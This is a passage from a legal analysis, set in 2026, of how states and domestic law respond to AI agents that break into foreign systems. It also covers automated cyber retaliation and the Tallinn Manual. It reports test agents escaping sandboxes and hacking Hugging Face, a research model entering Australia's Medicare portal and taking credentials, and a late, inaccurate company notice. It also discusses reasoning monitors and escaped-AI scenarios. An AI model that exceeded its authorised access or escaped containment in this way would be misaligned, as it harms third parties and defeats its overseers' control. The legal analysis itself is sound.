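A government agency ran the agent that shut down the imaginary hospital, so the shutdown was the state's own conduct. In the real intrusions of 2026, private companies ran the agents. International law places few duties directly on companies, so an injured government has to connect the intrusion to another state or show that another state neglected one of its own duties. If it can do neither, it can turn only to diplomacy and domestic law.

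### The intrusions of 2026

In July OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing several models on hacking exercises. It ran them in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through flaws in a software server that the company ran, then looked for answers to their exercises on other people's systems. From 11 July they ran commands on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and data. They took full control of one server, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's staff linked it to their agents on 20 July, and the company made this public the next day.

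Both companies are American and neither is a public body, so that case has little bearing on relations between states, but other cases may have more. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations. Anthropic has not named them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was a foreign government. In September the press also reported an intrusion into a German website.

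The most relevant case is Australian. In June OpenAI was running an experimental model, never meant for release, on research questions like those users might ask. One was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to OpenAI's explanation, largely reprinted in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". It gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with spending data from the national health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anybody's medical records. This seems to be the first known case of an AI agent hacking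 a government website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026).

OpenAI had set this agent to do research on the internet, and it got past the blocks on a foreign government's server. The agents in July, by contrast, had escaped from a sandbox.

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days between the entry and its discovery, and another 30 before OpenAI gave notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian side, drawing on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

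| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion while reviewing past test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and alerts the national cyber security centre |
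| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

The notice was late and incomplete. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has since said that it delayed the notice because it wanted to give the government a full account. Its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

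OpenAI's review found three more Australian bodies whose sites its models had used in questionable ways. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model obtained configuration data and operational logs through a public mapping tool. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the data they retrieved was meant to be accessible. At a national health statistics institute, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. These cases are legally less clear than the Medicare portal case because it is harder to say that the access was unauthorised.

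### What Australia alleged

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach while visiting New York. He complained that the agent had "infiltrated" a government website, and that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He set up a taskforce and said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anybody had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Combs (2026) reported the strongest version of the threat in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*.

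All of this concerns a company and domestic law. In his opening statement, Albanese did not claim that the United States or any other state was responsible, that anyone had violated Australia's sovereignty, or that Australia might take countermeasures.

He may have had several reasons. The facts gave him little basis for a claim against the United States, which is Australia's main ally, and a company threatened with prosecution and regulation is more likely to change its practices. Customary law grows partly out of how governments react to incidents, so Australia's decision to treat this one as a dispute with a company matters a little. But a government may have purely political reasons for not making a legal claim, so lawyers should not infer much from one case.

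### From a company to a state

The United States is not responsible for the portal breach merely because OpenAI has its headquarters there. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, private conduct is attributed to a state only in a few exceptional cases, and the breach probably fits none of them.

Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, such as ministries, armies, police forces and courts, to the state. OpenAI is not such an organ in law. A private body can count as an organ in fact, but in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia the International Court of Justice required "complete dependence" on the state, and a company with its own investors, customers and research plans is far from completely dependent. Even public ownership would not be enough to make the company's conduct attributable to the state, because the Commission's commentary treats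 a state-owned company as separate from the state unless it exercises public power or acts under the state's direction.

Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary's examples include prison security firms and airlines to which a state has delegated immigration checks. The body must also be acting in that capacity, so an airline does not act for the state when it overbooks a flight. Collecting medicine statistics to train a model is not an exercise of governmental authority by any ordinary standard.

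Article 8 applies when a person or group carries out the conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The agent is not a person, but lawyers can treat it as the company's tool and ask whether a state controlled the company. OpenAI chose the model, the task and the safeguards, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an American official took part in or knew about the break-in.

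The Court applies a strict test for control. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had helped the rebels choose their targets, but the Court declined to attribute their abuses to it because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the Court rejected that test as a general rule on attribution. A state has neither effective nor overall control of a company that is running its own tests.

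The American government has real power over AI companies, and in 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models. But the power to regulate a company is not control over a particular operation, just as licensing a bank or airline does not mean the company acts for the government.

Article 11 makes a state responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The Court did not regard the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act, but the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided that it should continue. Sympathy or support alone would not have been enough. In the Australian case OpenAI apologised, but a company cannot adopt conduct on a state's behalf. If American intelligence officers had learned of the opening and used it to go on reading files, Article 4 would cover what they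 did, because they would be a state organ.

### When the agent works for a government

A government contract affects whether the state is responsible for what a company's AI agent does, but does not settle the question. The type of arrangement matters most when the agent does something that nobody ordered, as it did in Australia. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, and of bodies with delegated public powers, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This rule does not extend to people who merely act on a state's instructions under Article 8. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private parties does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

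| Arrangement | Provision | Is an unordered break-in abroad the state's act? |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests its own model | None | No |
| A government institute runs the test | Article 4 | Yes, even against its own rules |
| A law authorises a company to defend government networks, and its agent strays while doing so | Article 5 | Yes |
| An agency hires a company to enter one foreign network, and the agent also enters others | Article 8 | Only if the extra intrusion was an integral part of an operation the agency directed or controlled |
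| An agency buys a lawful service, such as market research, and the agent hacks a site to complete it | Article 8 at most | Probably not |

Under the second row, the law oddly exposes public safety testers to more responsibility than the private developers whose products they test. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, belongs to the government. If an agent escaped from one of its hacking exercises and broke into a foreign ministry's systems, the intrusion would be Britain's own conduct, whereas the same accident at OpenAI would be OpenAI's alone. Britain would not necessarily have broken a rule, because some rules require intent and the British government does not accept that sovereignty is a rule.

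The third row depends on the wording of the authorisation. The Tallinn experts gave a similar example of a private emergency-response team that legislation authorises to defend government networks, but which acts for itself when it protects a private client. According to the Commission's commentary, the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, so an ordinary contract to buy software may not be enough. American cyber firms that attack foreign targets under the White House's authorisation of August 2026 would fit much more easily under either Article 5 or Article 8.

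In the last two rows, the outcome depends on evidence the victim is unlikely to have. A foreign government that finds an American company's agent in its systems cannot tell whether the task came from a researcher or a classified contract. OpenAI's account of a question about skin medicines is plausible and detailed, but Australia had to start from what the company told it.

### Due diligence

In the Tehran case, Iran was responsible from the first day for its own failure to protect the embassy, regardless of who the militants were. Due diligence applies similar reasoning to cross-border harm. Under the claimed rule, a state must take reasonable steps when somebody uses its territory to do serious harm to other states, so the injured state need not attribute the harmful act to that state.

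Two old cases are usually cited on a state's responsibility for what others do on its territory. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* judgment the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for giving no warning. The Court said every state is obliged not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" against other states' rights. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private company's plant that had damaged land in the United States. It also required the plant to use measuring instruments and limit its emissions. A company whose tests go wrong resembles the smelter more than the minelayer, because the harm is a by-product of its business.

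Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. The Netherlands regards it as an obligation in its own right, and Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Japan take similar views. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal belief that would make it a general obligation, and Britain, Israel and New Zealand are also unconvinced. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Sceptics take the voluntary wording as a sign that no binding duty exists. Supporters answer that *Corfu Channel*, a case about naval mines, states a general rule that also covers computers. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, so the government most likely to face a due diligence claim is one that has not accepted the obligation.

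Even on the supporters' view, Australia would have struggled. It would have had to establish at least three things.

The Tallinn experts set one limit on the duty by applying it only to operations with serious adverse consequences for the victim. The portal held spending statistics, and nobody has reported an outage or stolen patient records. The consequences were an investigation, repairs and a good deal of embarrassment.

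The duty also requires a link to territory. If OpenAI ran the model on servers in a third country, that country might owe the duty, although it would probably have known even less about the test than the US government. Because the rule concerns the use of territory, it does not clearly cover the United States on the basis of its legal authority over the company, though one could argue that it does.

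Knowledge is the hardest condition. The Tallinn experts thought it enough that a state should have known of an operation, but they rejected any general duty to take preventive measures. Australia's published position is narrower, expecting a state to act if it "is aware of an internationally wrongful act" coming from or through its territory and can stop it. OpenAI did not know of the breach until August, so the American government can hardly have known in June. The break-in was also not attributable to any state, so it was not an internationally wrongful act. The United States therefore did not breach its obligations under Australia's test.

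An AI agent can complete an intrusion in hours, so a due diligence duty that begins when a government learns of a particular operation will usually begin too late. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm would be more useful, and environmental law contains one. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence includes adopting suitable rules and enforcing them with a measure of vigilance. But the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities with harmful physical consequences. That idea might extend to an agent that burned out a foreign transformer, but it would not extend to one that copied files.

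The preventive view would also affect future claims. Since the disclosures of July and September 2026, no government that hosts a frontier developer can plausibly say it is unaware that test agents sometimes break into outside systems. This general knowledge of a risk creates no duty on the narrow view, but it does on the preventive view, so a state that did nothing about the risk could be answerable for the next breach if the harm was serious.

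### What reasonable care over testing might include

No court or government has defined reasonable care for AI testing. The changes OpenAI has made since July are a fair starting point for a definition, because they are precautions that a frontier developer was able to take.

The simplest safeguard is to restrict internet access. OpenAI now blocks live access in the research environments involved in the Australian breaches and gives its models stored copies of web pages, so they cannot attack the original sites. This makes the environments somewhat less realistic, but it would probably have prevented the Medicare breach.

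OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on the July evaluations. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and would also have detected the Australian activity. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, uses tools in training or evaluation.

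In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what had been happening. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A state would not have to operate these controls itself to show due diligence. On the *Pulp Mills* reasoning, it would need a law requiring them and some way to check compliance. UN experts explaining the voluntary norm in 2021 wrote that states are not expected to monitor all digital activity in their territory. That is a sensible answer to demands that governments police every hacker, but it is less persuasive where a few companies, all known to the authorities, run the riskiest tests.

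The remaining element is notice to the victim, the issue that angered Australia most. A government review of the breach made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, reports in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that one is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents caused by agents. The government did not publish the review's findings. A mandatory reporting law could oblige OpenAI to report to Canberra, but it would not oblige the United States to supervise OpenAI's tests, and an international notification norm would need wider agreement.

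### Hacking laws and negligence

Domestic law applies to companies directly, so it is the more natural route against OpenAI, but legislatures wrote the hacking offences with human intruders in mind. Australia's Criminal Code punishes a person who intentionally causes access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to somebody who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen the Medicare portal as a target or known at the time that the model was inside it. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, likewise said of the Hugging Face intrusion in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence lies in hacking knowingly.

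Prosecutors could try to charge the company itself. Under the Australian code, they can prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture tolerated the offence. They would still need a physical act by an employee, officer or agent of the company, and the code's drafters in the 1990s did not mean software when they wrote "agent".

The review therefore also sought options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to stop it. An equivalent for AI agents would remove the problem of intent, because a court would examine the company's safeguards instead of anyone's state of mind. It would also let courts decide what testing procedures are adequate, and other governments could adopt their answers.

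Negligence needs no intent either. Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. The warning signs of late May would help its case, since they came about three weeks before the breach. OpenAI could reply that those signs came from agents escaping a sandbox, and that nobody had yet seen a research model break into a government website. The loss would also be hard to recover, because it consists largely of officials' time and common-law courts are reluctant to compensate financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Stone asks what a company owes the people who have to deal with what its software does, and under existing negligence law it may owe them very little.

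None of this would settle a dispute between Australia and the United States. A judgment against OpenAI would bind the company, but it would not establish that the American government had breached an obligation, and Australia may not take countermeasures without such a breach. Under Article 3 of the Commission's articles, international law alone determines whether a state has committed a wrong, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal in Sydney would decide the question. Australia would also need American cooperation to extradite a suspect, and probably American courts to collect damages if the company refused to pay.

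Domestic law becomes weaker as a state's involvement grows. In 2021 an American appeals court denied sovereign immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company sued by WhatsApp, even though NSO argued that it worked for foreign governments. Contractors therefore cannot count on immunity, but the governments that hire them usually can. If an American intelligence agency had sent the agent into the Medicare portal, the agency could expect immunity from a civil suit in an Australian court, and Australia would have to pursue its claim directly against the United States.

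## May a state let an AI system strike back without a human decision?

Proving which government is behind an intrusion can take weeks or months, but an operator that finds a hostile AI agent inside its power grid may have only minutes to act. Governments therefore have a reason to let software reply automatically. International law has no general rule that a person must approve each reply to a cyber operation. Haataja notes that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons excludes autonomous cyber systems, and that governments generally have no public policy on them. But the state must meet the same legal conditions whether an officer or a program chooses the reply, and several of those conditions depend on facts that network monitoring cannot reveal.

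### Blocking, disabling and destroying

Haataja considers an imaginary system called Chaos, which protects a state's government networks and critical infrastructure without real-time human control. Chaos first tries to block a hostile operation. If that fails, it traces the operation to computers in another country and disrupts them. Whether this is lawful depends mainly on what happens abroad.

| Automatic reply | Legal basis the state needs | What the software has to get right |
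|---|---|---|
| Blocks hostile traffic at home | None | Which traffic is hostile |
| Traces the operation abroad and collects evidence | None for most governments; on the French view, a justification for entering the foreign system | The route the operation took |
| Disables a server abroad | A countermeasure or necessity, at least where sovereignty counts as a rule | Who is responsible, who owns the server and what else depends on it |
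| Destroys equipment abroad | Self-defence | All of that, and whether an armed attack is under way that only force can stop |

A state needs no legal excuse for blocking traffic because it is only exercising authority over its own equipment. Blocking also provides much of the benefit of responding quickly, since the urgent task is usually to stop the damage. The legal difficulty arises when blocking is not enough.

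### Self-defence at machine speed

Only an armed attack justifies a destructive reply, and whether one has occurred depends largely on harm in the physical world. Chaos would have to measure deaths, injuries and damage as well as disrupted computers. A program that monitors a power grid can detect that a substation has gone offline, but not that a patient has died in a hospital without power. A government could set a technical trigger in advance, such as the loss of a certain number of substations. Haataja doubts this would be enough, because governments also weigh political and strategic factors that nobody can write into code.

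Force must also be necessary. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) lists negotiation, sanctions, police action and cyber defences short of force among the alternatives to consider. The victim need not try them first if it can reasonably expect them to fail, and lawyers almost always presume they would fail while an attack is under way. That presumption suits an invasion better than a cyber operation, which a defender can often end by disconnecting the affected machines. In one of Haataja's examples, during a diplomatic crisis, Chaos discovers malware that would let another state shut down power grids or open the floodgates of dams. Force is hard to justify if the defender can delete the malware.

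Roscini adds that a victim should normally demand that the attacker stop, unless the demand would be pointless. A system authorised to use force would therefore have to send the demand itself or wait for a person to do so. Someone must also be able to halt the system if the Security Council takes effective measures to protect the victim, because such measures suspend the right of self-defence.

The requirement of immediacy limits how late a state may respond, but it does not require a reply within seconds, so it weakens the case for automatic force. In *Nicaragua*, the Court objected to American measures that began months after the rebels' main offensive in El Salvador had failed. While an attack continues, however, a state may take time to find out who is responsible or to try diplomacy. Speed makes a legal difference only if the victim would otherwise lose its ability to defend itself.

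If another state launches an all-out cyberattack on a power grid, the victim may have no time to check whether its firewalls have held or whether a milder reply would work. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that the victim may do this checking beforehand, by testing its defences and setting its software to respond only to an attack of that kind. If a foreign service instead sends infected emails to a power plant's engineers, the operator has time to warn staff and search the network, so immediate force would be unlawful. The argument does not deal with attribution, because tests can show in advance that the firewalls would fail, but not who will launch the attack.

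Lawyers understand proportionality in self-defence in two ways. One approach compares the harm done by the reply with the harm done by the attack. The Court seemed to take this approach in *Oil Platforms*, when it found an American operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels disproportionate to the mining of one warship, which had not sunk. This approach would be easier to program, but most scholars, including Roscini, reject it because matching harm for harm could leave a state without an effective defence. They instead compare the reply with what the victim needs to do to stop the attack. The Court also judged the American operation as a whole. An AI agent that assessed each of its strikes separately could judge every one proportionate while the total became excessive.

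Roscini thinks AI could advise the people who decide, for example by forecasting civilian harm or estimating whether an attack will resume. He doubts that software can judge reasonableness, partly because, as a 2019 Red Cross study argued, it links patterns without understanding concepts. That description fits current models poorly, since they can handle abstract legal argument. A better objection is that a foreign government's intentions may not appear in any data the system can reach. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasili Arkhipov, second-in-command of a Soviet submarine, refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo because he did not believe that the American ships were attacking. Soviet procedure required his consent. Designers would have to build a similar check into an automatic system.

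### Countermeasures and the duty to ask first

Most hostile cyber operations fall short of an armed attack, so the strongest lawful reply is usually a countermeasure. A countermeasure requires legally attributing the operation to a state, but a technical trace leads only to a computer. Margulies warns that an agent trained on past cases may wrongly attribute an operation to a frequent past culprit, such as Iran. Human confirmation is a limited safeguard because people tend to trust a machine's answer and check it only briefly.

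The victim must also call on the wrongdoer to comply before taking countermeasures. Under Article 52 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, urgency excuses the victim from giving notice and offering to negotiate, but not from making this call. On a strict reading, a program that disabled a foreign server within a second of detecting an intrusion would therefore break the rule. Some governments are less strict. Jeremy Wright said in his 2018 speech that Britain did not accept a duty to give notice in every case, since notice could expose sensitive capabilities.

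A government might try to meet the requirement by announcing in advance that its systems will disable any server that attacks its power grid. This would warn potential attackers, but the government would not have asked a particular state to end a particular breach. No court has decided whether a general warning would be enough.

A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, though not exactly equal to it. In the *Air Service* arbitration of 1978, France had refused to let an American airline change to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal did not find this clearly disproportionate, and said that such judgments can "at best be accomplished by approximation". Margulies infers that victims have a margin of error. He would extend it to states that use autonomous agents, provided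 they take feasible precautions:

- They map a likely adversary's networks before any incident.
- They use more than one system, so that one can monitor another.
- They help to repair unintended damage, for example by supplying a patch.
- They regularly review how the agent performs.

He acknowledges that the law is only moving towards such a duty. The first precaution also raises a legal problem, because in France's view a state that enters foreign networks to map them has already breached sovereignty.

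Countermeasures should be reversible where possible. In the 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the Danube. The Court found the diversion disproportionate, partly because of its continuing effects on the ecology of the Hungarian side. Flooding a server with traffic is much easier to undo, because the server recovers when the flood stops. But if the flood cuts investors off from a financial network, they cannot recover the trades they missed. Haataja suggests that autonomous software could erase itself after a set time and that its designers could limit where it spreads, which would both help keep an automatic reply temporary.

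### When nobody knows who is responsible

A government that cannot attribute a cyberattack can still plead necessity. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other measures had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Germany has said that in narrow circumstances necessity can justify active operations against malicious cyber activity when the conditions for countermeasures are not met. If a hijacked server in a neutral country were sending commands to malware in a government's power grid, that government might therefore disable the server before it knew who had hijacked it.

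Software would struggle to establish that the conditions are met. It would have to know that the operator could not simply isolate the affected plant, and it could not tell from a server's address whether another country's emergency service depends on that server. A government that had ignored clear warnings about the flaw might also lose the plea, because it had helped create the peril.

Necessity cannot excuse aggression or a breach of any other peremptory norm (a rule from which states may never depart), so it is a poor basis for a destructive reply. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to compensate the server's owner. The plea suits a brief shutdown of one machine that somebody has examined, and a state can rarely use it to justify an automatic reply.

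### The wrong state or the wrong server

An automatic reply can hit the wrong state if the system attributes the attack to the wrong government, or if the attacker is working through computers in a third country. Good faith does not excuse a countermeasure against the wrong state. Governments that accept a duty of due diligence might argue that the third country breached it by failing to stop the misuse of its servers. But that duty depends on what the country knew or should have known, and a system that replies within seconds leaves no time to warn it.

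Lawyers disagree about whether a mistake can excuse force used in self-defence. On a literal reading of Article 51, a state that responds to an attack that never happened has used force unlawfully, however careful it was. Others hold that an honest and reasonable mistake excuses it. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that its mistaken belief in an attack might relieve it of legal responsibility. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil were among the states that seemed to agree. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 judges a decision to use self-defence by the information available at the time. Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts the excuse, but only for on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate.

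The main reason to excuse such mistakes is that attackers hide their identity and plans, so a state liable for every honest error might hesitate to defend itself at all. The main reason not to excuse them is that an innocent state would bear the loss, as with countermeasures that spill over. One compromise would be to treat the act as not unlawful but still require compensation, although lawyers dispute whether existing law requires it.

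Under these rules, a government that disables the wrong state's server for an hour as a countermeasure has broken the law even if it was careful, yet one that destroys the server in mistaken self-defence may have an excuse. Governments therefore have an incentive to call their replies self-defence, although they would need reasonable grounds to believe that an armed attack was under way.

Milanovic's limited excuse does not fit automatic systems well, even though they react at once, because a program has no honest belief in the ordinary sense and the people who deployed it had months to deliberate. A court would probably ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the system for this purpose. The government would have to show that it had trained the system on enough sound data, tested it under realistic conditions and reviewed whether its use would be lawful. The government should carry this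 burden because it holds the test records and logs.

Additional checks would include requiring a very high level of confidence before the system acts, hiring hackers to try to deceive it, and testing it against other autonomous systems, because two defensive agents can provoke each other. One agent might probe a foreign server to trace an intrusion, and the other might classify the probe as an attack and disable the computer it came from. The first could then treat that as an escalation, starting a fight that neither government had decided on. It is unsettled whether a reasonable state must already run such checks or whether governments would have to adopt a stricter standard to require them. The stricter standard is easier to defend for systems that can use force, because a death or a war cannot be undone.

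### Force against an AI system in another country

A government might also want to use force first, against a dangerous AI system on foreign territory. In September 2026 an American think tank proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres that develop advanced AI, and critics widely called the idea reckless, according to *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Bombing a data centre is a use of force. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, an article on sabotage in the AI race, lists the only three exceptions to the ban on force: the host state's consent, Security Council authorisation, and self-defence.

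Consent is the simplest legal basis for acting if an agent has escaped its developer's control and the host government wants help. If copies are running in several countries, each government has to agree. States could also consent in advance through a treaty that banned certain systems and allowed members to destroy them, but it would not bind states outside it. The Security Council could authorise force against any state, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto a resolution.

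Self-defence requires an armed attack that has begun or, in the view of many governments, is imminent. Training a powerful model does not meet either condition. Roscini finds no basis in Article 51 or in state practice for using force against an attack that is merely possible. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would have used it to build weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Haataja recounts that most governments rejected a 2002 United States proposal to extend self-defence to threats that were not yet imminent.

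Supporters of early action can reply that advanced AI may give no warning. If a hostile system copies itself to computers around the world, the last chance to stop it has passed before it does any damage. But Australia's last-opportunity test for an imminent attack covers only an attacker clearly committed to attacking. A model still in training does not meet that condition, and its developer may have no hostile purpose. Grimal and Pollard (2022) go further and defend pre-emptive force against a latent threat that is not imminent, a position they call controversial. This position would be hard to limit if applied to AI. Because experts disagree about which systems are dangerous, rival governments could each claim a right to bomb the other's laboratories.

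The case for force is stronger if an escaped agent is already wrecking power stations from servers abroad. The damage might be grave enough to count as an armed attack, but it is unclear who the attacker would be. Brazil and the African Union's members would look for a state behind it, and there might be none. The American "unwilling or unable" doctrine does not require one, but it was developed for armed groups, not software that nobody controls. Terranova (2023), who examines the doctrine in relation to AI, suggests removing the word "unable". The doctrine would then permit an attack on a country whose government refused to act, but not on one whose government had tried and failed to shut the agent down.

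Even where self-defence is available in principle, a strike on a data centre may be unnecessary, because copies of the system elsewhere would survive, and disproportionate, because other users would suffer. A 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), and some banks in the United Arab Emirates reported outages after the 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres there. The Intercept (2026) reports that even the companies that run such centres may not know what their customers use them for. An attacker could therefore struggle to tell whether a building holds the dangerous system, ordinary business records or both.

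A strike can also start a war. Lawyers writing in Just Security conclude that Iran began an international armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain when it bombed targets there, including data centres. A war between nuclear powers could be worse than anything the AI system was likely to do.

Remotely disabling the servers that run an escaped agent would do less harm, and a government could defend it under the plea of necessity. As in the *Torrey Canyon* case, the danger would be nobody's deliberate act and the intervention would be limited. Since the measure must be the only way to avert the peril, the government would normally have to ask the host state to act first. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law, describes legal scholar Jon Truby's argument that governments should prepare a legal and diplomatic plan for a superintelligent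 system that escapes human control. Agreed contacts and shutdown procedures would make the request to the host state much quicker. Without them, the agent would keep running while officials found out who could switch off the servers.

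## How was the Tallinn Manual made, and have states followed it?

Lawyers turn to the Tallinn Manual on nearly every question discussed so far, but no government has adopted it and it is not legally binding. Its authority depends on how the experts reached their conclusions and on whether governments use those conclusions when they write their own positions or respond to an attack.

### From invitation to printed text

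The US Naval War College held the first major legal conference on cyber operations in 1999. International lawyers turned to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and did not return to cyber operations in large numbers until after events such as the 2007 operations against Estonia. The introduction to the first edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), gives this history.

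In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn invited a group of specialists to write a manual on cyber warfare. NATO accredits the centre, which does training and research for the alliance but sits outside its command structure. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the Naval War College, led the project. The group consisted of practising lawyers, academics and technical experts, who all took part in a personal capacity, even if they worked for governments.

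The centre also invited observers from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to Eichensehr's review of the first edition. The observers took part in the discussions and drafting, but the experts could adopt a rule without their consent.

The first edition covered only operations that involve force or take place during an armed conflict. Most hostile operations do neither, so in 2013 the centre began a second edition, with a new group of 19 experts, that would also cover peacetime law. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* describes how the two projects differed.

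| | First edition (2013) | Second edition (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | The experts themselves, working in teams | Specialists in each subject, many of them members of the group |
| Meetings | Eight plenary sessions of three days each, 2010–2012 | Three week-long sessions and a final plenary, 2015–2016 |
| Peer review | After the plenary sessions | Before and after the experts' sessions, by more than 50 reviewers |
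| Governments | Kept their distance | More than 50 states and international organisations discussed the drafts |

Two groups wrote the second edition, and neither checked the other's rules. The new group replaced the first nine rules of the original, including those on sovereignty, but the original experts kept control of the rest of their text. Rule 69, on the use of force, therefore comes from lawyers who finished their work in 2012, when governments had published almost no views on cyber operations.

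### Governments at the table

The Dutch foreign ministry held three two-day meetings, which it called the Hague Process, where states could comment on working drafts of the second edition. The Asser Institute's *The Tallinn Manual 2.0 and The Hague Process* (2016) records the reasons given by the ministry's legal adviser, Marten Zwanenburg. He explained that states need to know which rules apply in order to tell when someone breaks them, and that only a limited number of countries had so far taken part in the debate about those rules. He also valued the chance for governments to hear one another.

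Legal advisers from more than 35 states attended a consultation in April 2015, according to Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0*. Schmitt wrote in Just Security in 2017 that all five permanent members of the Security Council took part in the process. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. Some governments also sent written comments.

The comments changed the text. A representative of the US State Department found a basic error that led the experts to rewrite much of one chapter, and some experts changed their minds after hearing a government's argument. But no government had a vote. If a state put forward a reasonable view that none of the experts shared, the commentary mentions the view without naming the state. Readers therefore cannot tell which state held the view, though a government's legal adviser would want to know.

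### Rules above, disagreement below

The second edition has 154 rules, each followed by commentary. The experts had to adopt every rule unanimously, and they meant each one to state the law as it stood in June 2016, when they approved the text. They left out advice on good practice and proposals for improving the law.

Unanimity pushed them towards broad wording. Rule 2, for example, gives a state authority over cyber infrastructure, people and activities on its own territory, subject to its international obligations. Schmitt himself calls it "hardly a normative epiphany". The harder questions went into the commentary, where the experts graded their disagreements:

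- an even split, with roughly half on each side;
- a clear majority and a minority;
- a view that only one or two members held;
- a view that the experts "acknowledge" as reasonable, usually a government's, though none of them held it;
- a point on which the law is plainly unsettled.

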